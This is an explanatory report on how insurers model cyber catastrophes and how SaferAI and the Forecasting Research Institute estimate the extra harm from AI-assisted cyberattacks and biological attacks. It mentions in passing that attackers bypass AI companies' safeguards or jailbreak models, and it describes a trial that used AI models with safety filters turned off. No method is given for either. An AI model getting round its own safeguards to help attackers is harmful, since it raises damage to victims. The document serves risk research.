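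Luck limited the losses from cyberattacks in 2017. NotPetya's release did not coincide with Ukraine's tax deadline, which may have kept it from infecting more multinationals. Maersk rebuilt its network from the records of an office that was offline during the attack. A month earlier, WannaCry had spread to 200,000 computers in over 150 countries before a researcher found a "kill switch" in its code that stopped it. A modeller who used only the actual losses from these attacks would be treating such luck as normal.

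### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed operations, although there was no attacker. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected less than 1% of all Windows computers. An event that infected a quarter of them, as in the experts' severe case, would affect more than 25 times as many computers.

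In the following weeks, several companies estimated how much insurers would pay.

| Source | First estimate of insured loss | Firms included |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion | worldwide |
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion | worldwide |
| Parametrix, which monitors cloud services | $540 million to $1.08 billion | Fortune 500, without Microsoft |

Guy Carpenter wrote seven months later that losses had turned out lower than the market first expected. It classed the outage as a "Kitty-Cat", the industry's name for a mid-sized catastrophe. This suggests that the final figure is in the lower part of these ranges or below them. Even the highest estimate, $1.5 billion, is about 9% of a year's premiums and less than a quarter of the lowest modelled 1-in-50-year loss.

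Guy Carpenter's explanation is that firms restored 90% of the affected systems within 12 hours, roughly the waiting period in their policies. Some firms took much longer. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its loss at $500 million. An error of a few hours in the expected length of an outage could therefore greatly change the estimated insured loss, because the length determines how many firms' outages outlast the waiting period.

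First estimates of later events have been no more precise. When Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, CyberCube's preliminary loss estimate ranged from $38 million to $581 million, a 15-fold difference. The outage had already happened, so the range reflects only uncertainty about which firms were affected and how much they lost. A forecast made beforehand must also include uncertainty about how often such events occur.

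After an accident like CrowdStrike's, a modeller can compare the model's list of CrowdStrike customers with the firms that claimed, and check whether suppliers' failures stopped those firms from working. The claims also show how long firms take to recover and how much of their income is lost after the waiting period ends. If the model assumed an average outage of three days and most firms recovered in half a day, the modeller has good reason to assume shorter outages for accidents of this kind.

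Shortening it for attacks would be a mistake. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes and told customers how to repair their computers, and their data were intact. An attacker would try to prevent recovery, perhaps by deleting the backups first. CrowdStrike's error happened early on a Friday morning in Europe by chance, but attackers can choose when to strike. The criminals who attacked customers of the software company Kaseya in 2021 did so just before the American Independence Day weekend, when many IT staff were away, and disrupted as many as 2,000 businesses in 17 countries.

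An accident also does not show which supplier an attacker would choose. Programming errors can occur at any software company, and their frequency depends on how carefully the company tests its updates. Attackers look for the supplier that gives them the most access for the least effort, and switch to another when that supplier improves its defences, so a count of faulty updates cannot show how often attackers will succeed.

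As more firms kept backups and could restore their data without paying, ransomware criminals began to copy the data as well and threaten to publish it. Guy Carpenter reports that claimants mentioned stolen or compromised data in over 90% of ransomware incidents in the third quarter of 2023. Backups don't prevent this, so a model that gave firms full credit for them would have underestimated their losses. The modelling companies revised their estimates of how far ransomware spreads and what it costs, but only after the criminals had changed their methods.

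At the time of the CrowdStrike outage, the three models mostly did not cover accidents. Guy Carpenter urged the companies to add accidents, and the outage gives them an example to start from.

### Exaggerated models or a short record

No cyber event has yet caused insured losses near the modelled extremes. One explanation is that the models exaggerate. Guy Carpenter (2024) thinks that they may overstate catastrophe losses for small and medium-sized firms, because they cannot tell well-defended firms from badly defended ones. Coalition, a cyber insurer with its own model, argues that using revenue or location as a stand-in for a firm's actual technology may distort or even inflate the losses. This is a serious concern, since fewer than 10% of the 50,000 firms in Guy Carpenter's 2024 sample came with technical data. (Coalition sells insurance and collects such data from its customers, so it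 benefits if people accept the argument.)

Defenders may also be better at containing large events than the models assume. Cloud providers divide their systems into zones so that a failure in one does not spread to others. In late 2021, researchers found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component of a huge number of programs, and many users installed the fix within weeks. At least one modelling company, Guidewire, thought its scenarios were too extreme and removed some of Cyence's worst events.

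The other explanation is that the record is too short. Insurers have sold cyber cover since the mid-to-late 1990s. Even if a model's estimates are exactly right, there is a 60% chance of going 25 years without a 1-in-50-year loss, and an 88% chance of going that long without a 1-in-200-year loss. The useful record is shorter still, because few firms depended on cloud providers in the early years. Stephen Clark of Guidewire is right that "each year we don't witness a major cyber event tells us something too", but each such year adds only a little evidence.

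CyberCube puts the chance of a $24 billion loss at 2% a year, and Cyence puts it at 0.5%. A decade without such a loss would be weak evidence about which estimate is right. Someone who began with equal confidence in both would end the decade only 54% confident in Cyence's. It would take about 46 years without such a loss to make Cyence's estimate twice as likely as CyberCube's, and both companies would have replaced their models many times by then.

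Past events are more informative than the absence of a catastrophe alone, because they show how far attackers got and what they did next. The table uses Guy Carpenter's preliminary estimates for MOVEit and Change Healthcare, and the Geneva Association's figures for SolarWinds.

| Event | What the attackers did | Organisations affected | Insured loss | Loss per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
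| NotPetya, 2017 | destroyed data | at least 2,000 | about $3 billion | $1.5 million |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | spied on users of network software | up to 18,000 | $90 million | $5,000 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | stole files from users of a transfer program | about 2,620 | $500 million | $190,000 |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | disabled a medical payments company | about 63,000 | $50 million | $800 |

The number of victims does not reliably predict the loss. SolarWinds affected up to nine times as many organisations as NotPetya but cost insurers only 3% as much, largely because the hackers, whom American officials linked to Russian intelligence, wanted to steal secrets. If they had destroyed data at all 18,000 organisations, at NotPetya's average cost per organisation, the insured loss would have been $27 billion, more than the 1-in-200-year loss in two of the three models.

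That figure is more an upper limit than an estimate. A few multinationals account for much of NotPetya's cost, and the SolarWinds hackers exploited only a small share of the networks they could enter. Cyber policies also have limits, and many insurers offer no more than $5 million per policy. Still, the SolarWinds attack makes the modelled extremes harder to dismiss as impossible, because the hackers reached enough organisations at once to cause very large losses. Whether hackers cause such losses depends on their aims, which an insurer cannot learn from the small claims that spying produced.

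Guy Carpenter's staff have warned of errors in both directions. Davis and Cordonnier (2024), in *Evolution of Cyber Cat Modeling to Overcome Limitations*, warned that standard model results might not capture the full size of emerging catastrophes. A month later, the company wrote that the models may overstate losses for small firms. Both can be true, because a model can overstate the damage from malware at small firms and also leave out a failure like CrowdStrike's. An insurer that halves every modelled loss because nothing so large has happened would correct the overstatement but underestimate emerging catastrophes even more.

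## SaferAI's nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyber catastrophe models simulate events that hit many firms at once. SaferAI, an organisation that researches AI risk management, has instead estimated the yearly damage from particular kinds of attack and how much that damage grows when attackers use AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack and concluded that the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of them. They advise readers not to base decisions on the exact figures. But they published nearly every input for one of the nine models, so outsiders can check how they calculated its result. Companies that sell catastrophe models rarely publish this much.

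### Four factors and nine scenarios

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method in six steps:

1. Choose a manageable number of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of victim and a kind of attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, called the baseline.
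4. Choose measurable signs of AI ability, such as test scores.
5. Ask experts what each factor would become if attackers had an AI with a given score. The increase over the baseline is the uplift.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range for the yearly damage.

Every scenario has the same four factors:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

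An attacker in these models can be one person or a gang. Separate factors distinguish AI that draws in new criminals from AI that helps existing ones attack or succeed more often. Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and multiplying the chances of getting through each step. AIR's panel also divided a truck bombing into steps and multiplied their chances.

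The table lists the nine scenarios and the direction of the change in expected damage.

| Scenario | Attacker | Change with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by email | lone amateur | higher (largest rise) |
| Data theft and extortion | one to three people | higher |
| Theft and sale of login details | one to three people | higher |
| Flooding a company's website with traffic | gang of about ten | higher |
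| Ransomware against small firms | gang of about ten | higher |
| Ransomware against large firms | gang of about ten | lower |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | capable state unit | higher |
| Sabotage of a major power company | capable state unit | higher |
| Spying on a weapons maker | top state unit | lower |

Murray and colleagues left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make no real difference, so seven out of nine is not an estimate of the share of all cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

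### A ransomware gang without AI

In the scenario with published inputs, gangs of about ten people with about $1 million in resources rent ransomware from larger criminal groups and attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. They steal the victim's data as well as encrypt it.

Murray and colleagues estimated the number of gangs by starting with about 700 "affiliates", the customers who rent ransomware. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of the right size and that 40% of those gangs attacked firms of the right size, leaving 80. They then assumed that 40% of the 80 both stole and encrypted data, leaving 32, and that 29% of the 32 broke in by the scenario's route, leaving about ten. Other plausible shares gave estimates from one gang to 40.

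A calculation from staff time suggested a limit of about 150 attempts a year per gang, while past attacks suggested 350. SaferAI chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500. Multiplying the chances of success at each step gave an attempt a 6.4% chance of succeeding overall. The damage consists of a recovery cost of $650,000 and a ransom that averages $165,000 across all victims, because about 30% of them pay around $550,000 each.

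Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would succeed 128 times a year in total. At roughly $0.8 million per success, the damage would come to $102 million a year.

As a check, Murray and colleagues calculated that each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people they believed to be in the business earned at that rate, victims would pay about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that victims paid $813 million in 2024. The match gives some support to the assumed income per criminal, but it doesn't test the shares that reduced 200 gangs to ten, because the calculation scales up from income per person without using those shares.

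The inputs have much the same gaps as the record of terrorist plots. Criminals publicise their successes, victims often hide attacks, and hardly anyone counts failed attempts. Murray and colleagues also treat the past two or three years as free of AI because the models of the time were poor at hacking tests. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in one of the tests they use. But their recovery cost comes from a 2025 survey, when some criminals were already using AI. Experts then add their own estimate of the uplift from AI, so any uplift already in the baseline is counted twice.

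### From test scores to attack factors

Murray and colleagues looked at more than 20 tests of hacking ability and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and each puzzle's difficulty is measured by the fastest human team's time. BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had paid outside researchers. It has no measure of difficulty, so language models ranked the tasks by difficulty and a cybersecurity expert checked part of the ranking.

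The experts estimated each factor assuming that attackers had an AI able to complete a certain task and every easier one. Applying their estimates to a real AI system requires converting its score into one task, treated as the hardest it can complete. This is awkward because real systems fail some easy tasks and complete some hard ones.

On BountyBench, the best system known to Murray and colleagues had found five flaws, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in a ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. These positions add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would take the total past 113, so Murray and colleagues treat the system as one that completes the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually completed two of those 14 and three much harder ones. The result overstates the system's ability because it had three tries at each task, but the leaderboard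 lacked results for newer systems, so it probably understated what AI could do at the time. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

Each factor depends on only one of the tests. BountyBench scores determine the number of attackers and their attempts, and Cybench scores determine the ransom and the recovery cost. Murray and colleagues concede that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either test. Neither test measures skill at deceiving people, which is central to invoice fraud, so the largest rise in any scenario depends on someone's guess about how technical skill carries over to writing fraudulent emails.

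SaferAI reports in a later post, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, that estimated damage in the ransomware scenario rose much more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. BountyBench's harder tasks may partly explain the difference. Its realism may also have given the experts more information on which to base their estimates.

### What nine experts expected

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, with experienced forecasters leading the discussion between the two rounds of estimates. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors and five tasks from each test, and gave a range and a reason for each estimate. The exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, so SaferAI ran it for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms.

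The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If a step already works 60% of the time, AI can raise its success rate by at most two-thirds, whereas the number of gangs could rise tenfold.

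Their reasons show that they also disagreed about what holds criminals back. Some thought AI would bring in new gangs because technical skill would matter less. Others replied that the hardest part of entering the business is winning the trust of the criminals who rent out ransomware, some of whom demand a deposit. Some expected automation to free up most of a gang's time for more attempts, while others thought gangs would limit their attempts to avoid attention from the police. They were also divided on whether an AI that is good at programming would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

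Murray and colleagues measured how consistently each expert gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the others', as one might expect. They used a correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so several experts were confident even when they were nearly alone in their view. They may still have been right, since the majority can be mistaken. Test questions of the kind Cooke's method requires would have given some evidence of who was well calibrated, but the final estimates give all nine experts equal weight.

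Some answers were also odd. One expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every task on a test, however difficult. With nine experts, one such answer can noticeably shift an average.

### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues got their estimates from Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked it for an estimate in each of five roles, including a network defender, a malware analyst and an intelligence analyst. A second round did not improve the answers, so they used only one round. A human expert then checked all the estimates for implausible values.

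The case for this substitution is mostly practical. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on simulated expert panels, argues that language models may have learned enough from technical literature to give useful probabilities, and that they can produce thousands of estimates cheaply and fast enough to keep up with new threats. It cites earlier studies in which language models were well calibrated on forecasting questions. Researchers could check the answers to those questions, but they can't check an estimate of how many gangs would exist if criminals had a certain AI.

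Both the nine experts and Claude estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Some of this agreement may come from the baseline figures, which both saw. Claude's estimates of quantities were often lower than the experts', by as much as 70%.

Because three of the four factors are quantities, errors in the same direction multiply. If Claude's figures for gangs, attempts and damage were each half of the experts', its estimate of yearly damage would be an eighth of theirs. The actual gap was roughly that large. The experts expected much larger increases in total damage than Claude did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

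Claude's five roles also agreed with one another more than the nine people did. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because five answers from one language model are likely to contain the same mistakes, much as Dalkey's students shared mistaken beliefs. Claude sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI. The uplift should never have fallen, because the prompt specified that the more capable AI could complete all the easier tasks too.

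Murray and colleagues conclude that the totals based on Claude's answers may be systematically too low. That is reasonable if the experts were right, but the comparison can't show whether Claude or the experts were closer to the truth.

### How the simulation combines the answers

For each factor, the program fits a curve to each expert's low, middle and high values. It then picks an expert at random, draws one value for each factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values together. It repeats the random pick and draws 100,000 times to produce a range of possible yearly damage.

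Taking all the factors from one expert at a time matters because some experts are more pessimistic than others about every factor. Suppose one expects ten gangs with a 5% chance of success per attempt and another expects 30 gangs with a 15% chance. At 200 attempts per gang and $1 million per success, their estimates are $100 million and $900 million, which average $500 million. Averaging the factors first would give 20 gangs with a 10% chance, and a loss of only $400 million.

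The table shows Claude's estimates for the ransomware scenario. The last column describes an AI that "saturates" both tests, meaning it can complete the hardest tasks selected from each. Each value is the most likely one, with a 90% range in brackets where the report gives it. The chance of success is the product of the most likely values for the separate steps, but its ranges come from the simulation.

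| Factor | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that saturates both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% (0.4–15%) | 14% (1.3–18%) |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Yearly damage (product of the rows above) | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

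On these figures, the AI of late 2025 multiplies yearly damage by about 2.5, and a saturating AI multiplies it by about 5.7. (The baseline is $104 million rather than $102 million because it uses the unrounded damage per success.) The higher chance of success accounts for about 60% of the first increase, measured by logarithms as Murray and colleagues do. They found no factor that was consistently the most important across the nine scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker never ranked first.

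The simulation gives lower central figures. The most likely yearly damage is $103 million with the AI of late 2025 and $196 million with a saturating AI. Neither figure is comparable with the baseline of $102 million, which was calculated by multiplying the most likely values together, without simulation. When several uncertain factors multiply, most results are modest and a few are enormous, so the most common result lies well below the product of the most likely values. The near match between $103 million and the baseline is therefore not evidence that AI made no difference.

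The 90% range with the AI of late 2025 runs from $9 million to $1.75 billion, so the top is about 200 times the bottom. With a saturating AI, it runs from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The two ranges largely overlap, and both include the baseline.

These ranges express uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not how much the damage varies from one year to the next. An insurer could easily misread the top of the first range as meaning that one year in 20 would bring losses of at least $1.75 billion, which is what the same figure would mean on an exceedance curve. Murray and colleagues accept that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of exceeding a given loss, and that the method handles rare, extreme damage poorly.

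AI raises the estimated damage per attack by 12%, from $815,000 to $915,000. This increase is also small compared with ordinary changes in the data. In the survey that supplied the recovery cost, the average cost for firms of all sizes fell by almost half in a single year.

### Two scenarios in which damage fell

Claude attributed the lower damage in the espionage scenario to the AI of the time slowing down or misleading highly skilled attackers. It made a similar argument about the size of the ransom in ransomware attacks on large firms. This may be right, but Murray and colleagues identify a second cause, unrelated to hackers.

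For quantities, SaferAI calculates the average as one-sixth of the sum of the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value. If the baseline number of gangs has bounds of 1 and 40 and a most likely value of 10, the average is 13.5. If Claude keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the bounds to 8 and 12, the average falls to 10 and the expected damage drops by about a quarter. If all four factors fell by the same proportion, the expected damage would drop by about 70%.

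Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, so the two falls may reflect how it makes estimates more than any harm AI does to attackers. Murray and colleagues found that the same narrowing lowered individual factors in three scenarios where total damage still rose, so those rises could be too small. The count of seven rises in nine scenarios is less informative than it looks, because the width of a range can determine whether a small change is a rise or a fall.

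### Attackers and defenders who react

The mapping from test scores to damage stays fixed while attackers and defenders change. Murray and colleagues give the example of a well-known ransomware group that used to steal data and encrypt it, but now increasingly just steals it. If half of the ten gangs in the ransomware scenario made the same switch, they would no longer count towards it, and the modelled baseline damage would fall from $104 million to $52 million, although all ten gangs would still be extorting money. No other scenario would include them, because the one on data theft covers groups of one to three people.

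Two pairs of scenarios come closer to measuring substitution. Within each pair, the attackers are the same but the victims differ in size. One pair compares a small firm with a large one, and the other compares a regional power company with a major one. Murray and colleagues wanted to see whether AI would let attackers move up to bigger, better-defended targets. They found little sign of this for ransomware, where AI raised the number of gangs attacking small firms but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. For power companies, the number of attackers grew more for the large targets, but successful attacks grew more for the small ones. Claude estimated each scenario separately, so the model doesn't subtract attackers who move to large targets from the count for small ones.

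Defences do not improve in any of the nine models. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may hold for a while, but a moderate improvement in defence would cancel the uplift. A 2.5-fold increase disappears if an attack's chance of success falls by 60%. The professionals surveyed by CyberCube and Munich Re thought that good security practice cuts a firm's chance of becoming a victim by 50% to 80%.

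The models also assume that every attacker can use the AI without restrictions, either by bypassing a company's safeguards or by using a model that anyone can download and modify. If half of the gangs lacked such access and carried on as before, the damage with the AI of late 2025 would be about $181 million instead of $258 million. The method could include access as a fifth factor, but Murray and colleagues left it out because determined attackers can still defeat most safeguards.

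A commenter on SaferAI's post doubted the whole approach because it left out how attackers and victims react. He thought attacks would multiply once they became very profitable, and victims would invest in defence once they were losing too much money. He would rather ask experts directly how much damage they expect from a given AI, because they can allow for such reactions in their answers.

SaferAI's figures illustrate the first part of his argument. In the table above, each gang's ransom income rises from $2.1 million a year to about $5 million with the AI of late 2025, yet the number of gangs grows only from ten to 12. One would expect such a rise in income to attract more criminals, unless trust and reputation keep them out, as some of the experts believed.

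In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's researchers accept that the biggest drawback of their models for now is probably that they are static. But they doubt that asking experts broad questions directly would work better. Experts in their workshops said narrow questions were easier to answer, and people answering a broad question may each have a different scenario in mind. The critic replied that if experts agree on the narrow facts but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the facts combine, which the organisers have decided for them.

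Narrow questions show where experts differ, as they did over the number of gangs, but they don't help with a reaction that the formula has no term for. SaferAI hopes to ask experts both narrow and broad questions in future and use the broad answers to correct the detailed model, which would at least show how much the missing reactions matter.

### The case for publishing uncertain numbers

AI companies usually manage such risks with capability thresholds. If a model passes a test of dangerous ability, the company adds safeguards. Murray and colleagues object that these thresholds don't measure the harm itself, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards reduce it enough. With an estimate of expected damage, regulators could set limits, as they do in aviation, where the most dangerous failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

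SaferAI's main argument for publishing now, despite the uncertainty, is that specific numbers let experts identify exactly where they disagree. It compares its work with WASH-1400, the 1975 study that introduced probabilistic risk assessment for American nuclear reactors. Critics attacked the study's numbers, and the nuclear regulator partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the large failures regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such faults.

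The comparison supports publishing the model's structure more than its dollar figures. WASH-1400 was useful because it ranked the causes of accidents, and the ranking could be right even if the overall probability was wrong. SaferAI's most useful results may be similar. The experts' estimates imply that the steps at which attackers most often fail change as AI improves, which could help firms decide where to strengthen their defences. Unlike a reactor, though, attackers can respond to the study, so those steps may change again.

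Murray and colleagues also argue that numerical predictions are easier to disprove than verbal ones. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly statistics show no such rise, its makers have to reconsider. In practice, the ransomware model would be hard to refute, because the top of its range is 200 times the bottom and testing it would require counting successful attacks by gangs of a certain size on firms of a certain size. SaferAI has not yet compared its models with data on real incidents, which it calls an essential step.

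Other evidence could test the factors separately. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI governance non-profit GovAI, suggests looking for AI-written code in malware samples, following what criminals say about AI in their forums and tracking changes in the labour that fraud operations employ. A fall in the number of people a fraud gang needs would be more direct evidence of uplift than a change in total losses, which can have many causes.

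### Since the report

The column for the AI of late 2025 is now out of date. In November 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Over a year, the tasks would become almost three times as long at the first rate and almost six times as long at the second. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

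The saturated column is therefore probably the better guide to current AI. But the institute's measurements come from other tests and don't show whether a model has completed the hardest tasks in both Cybench and BountyBench, as SaferAI's definition requires. They also can't be converted into dollars, because an AI that completes tasks six times as long does not cause six times the damage.

Once a model saturates both tests, the estimates can't be used to compare later models, because any more capable AI gets the same score and so the same expected damage. Murray and colleagues chose tests that AI had not yet mastered to avoid this, but rapid progress in 2026 has left less room for improvement on the tests than they had expected.

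Even below the ceiling, AI systems with the same score may not be equally dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a dispute over Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered so dangerous that it started a programme costing over $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests. The critic of SaferAI's post also doubted that test scores were much help in predicting Mythos Preview's effects. SaferAI's researchers agreed that relying on two tests was a serious limitation. They plan to add trials on simulated networks, records of how AI systems behave during tests, and data on real incidents.

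SaferAI's nine scenarios leave out attacks in which people use AI to develop self-spreading software that damages data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models these attacks. GovAI describes its model as an initial step, because few published models explain how AI's hacking ability might lead to harm.

Such a worm would worry an insurer more than the attacks in SaferAI's ransomware scenario, because it could bring thousands of claims in the same week. Claims from the ransomware attacks would be spread over the year and among many insurers.

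## Expert forecasts of AI-assisted biological attacks

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, published a study in which it asked people directly how likely a biological disaster was. It then asked how their answers would change if language models reached particular levels of ability. SaferAI, by contrast, broke each cyberattack into steps and asked for an estimate of each.

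### The question and the answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Among the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

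The experts then repeated the estimate for several hypothetical AI abilities. In one case, an AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests troubleshooting of virology experiments. In another, AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. For the influenza case, the experts also estimated the risk with two safeguards in place. The first was that AI companies would keep their models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). The second was that companies that make genetic material to order would have to screen customers and orders.

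| Assumption | Median expert's yearly probability | Return period | Expected deaths a year, at 100,000 per epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about AI | 0.3% | 333 years | 300 |
| AI matches the top virology team | 1.5% | 67 years | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 80 years | 1,250 |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 250 years | 400 |

The expected deaths in the last column are minimums, because they assume 100,000 deaths per epidemic and the question covers any epidemic that kills more than that. If such epidemics killed a million people on average, every figure in the column would be ten times as large.

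The superforecasters gave similar answers, although Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier tournament had generally put biological risks lower than the experts did.

These are also not probabilities of a terrorist attack. In a follow-up survey, the institute defined "human-caused" to include accidents such as laboratory leaks. If the first panel understood the term the same way, part of the 0.3% is the risk of accidents rather than attacks.

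### How far apart the forecasters were

In the follow-up survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists almost the same question, except that an epidemic causing $1 trillion in damage also counted. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, probabilities of 0.005% and 1% would imply five and 1,000 expected deaths a year.

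The average of these answers must be higher than the median. Even if every forecaster had given the lowest answer possible for their quarter of the group, the average would be 0.33%. If the top quarter averaged 5%, the overall average would be at least 1.3%. A government that gives every forecaster equal weight needs the average to calculate an expected loss, and the median could be several times too low.

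Comparing two medians can also mislead. A rise in the median from 0.3% to 1.5% doesn't necessarily mean that the typical expert thought AI would make an epidemic five times as likely, as an example with three invented experts shows.

| | No assumption about AI | AI matches the top team | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 times |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.3 times |
| Expert C | 2% | 2.2% | 1.1 times |
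| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.3 times |

The medians rise fivefold although two of the three experts expect hardly any change.

### Separating the speed of AI from its effects

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking how a Democratic election victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash. In the epidemic study, the condition was a measurable AI ability, reached in the first quarter of 2026. The overall risk then has two parts:

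risk = (chance AI reaches the ability × risk if it does) + (chance it does not × risk if it does not)

Suppose an expert puts the risk at 1.5% if AI reaches the ability and 0.17% if it doesn't. If she thinks AI has a 10% chance of reaching it, her overall estimate is 0.3%. A colleague who accepts both of her risk figures but thinks the chance is 50% would estimate 0.8%. They disagree only about how likely AI is to reach the ability, but someone who saw only their overall estimates might think they disagree about terrorism.

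The design also keeps a forecast useful if forecasters misjudge when AI will gain the ability. Once AI has it, anyone can use the 1.5% figure instead of the 0.3% figure without a new survey.

However, the difference between the two numbers includes more than the effect of the ability. If AI matched the best virologists by early 2026, it would probably be improving quickly in other ways too. An expert who reasoned like this would have raised her estimate partly because of abilities that the question didn't mention.

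### A threshold crossed years early

Most participants thought AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030. The institute then tested this with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it in April 2025, more than five years earlier than most had forecast. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists average 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own expertise, and o3 scores 43.8% on the whole test.

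Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve in other subjects. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best AI to reach 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

Taken at face value, the conditional forecast now implies a 1.5% risk in 2028. That figure still holds if the experts got the dates wrong only because they misjudged how fast AI would improve, since that mistake doesn't affect their views about harm. But they may have misjudged what passing the test shows. An expert might have assumed that any AI able to beat top virologists could also turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. If an AI can pass without being able to do that, her 1.5% is too high.

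The follow-up survey somewhat supports the second explanation. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters after o3 had passed the threshold, yet the median forecast was 0.3%, not 1.5%. The comparison is rough because some or all of these forecasters were not on the first panel, and some may not have heard about o3's result. Still, o3's passing the threshold seems to have changed opinion much less than the first panel's answers implied.

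### From test scores to laboratory work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 that tested the link between test scores and practical skill. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks relevant to producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models, including o3, with the safety filters turned off. Parry and colleagues had asked their forecasters to predict the share of each group that would complete the three core tasks.

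| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI passed the virology test sooner than forecasters expected, but it helped beginners in a laboratory less than they expected. We therefore can't infer from an error about when AI will reach a capability whether the same forecasters overestimated or underestimated the harm.

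Too few people succeeded in the trial to rule out a benefit from AI. Nine people finished the core tasks, five without AI and four with it, and Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial therefore had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.

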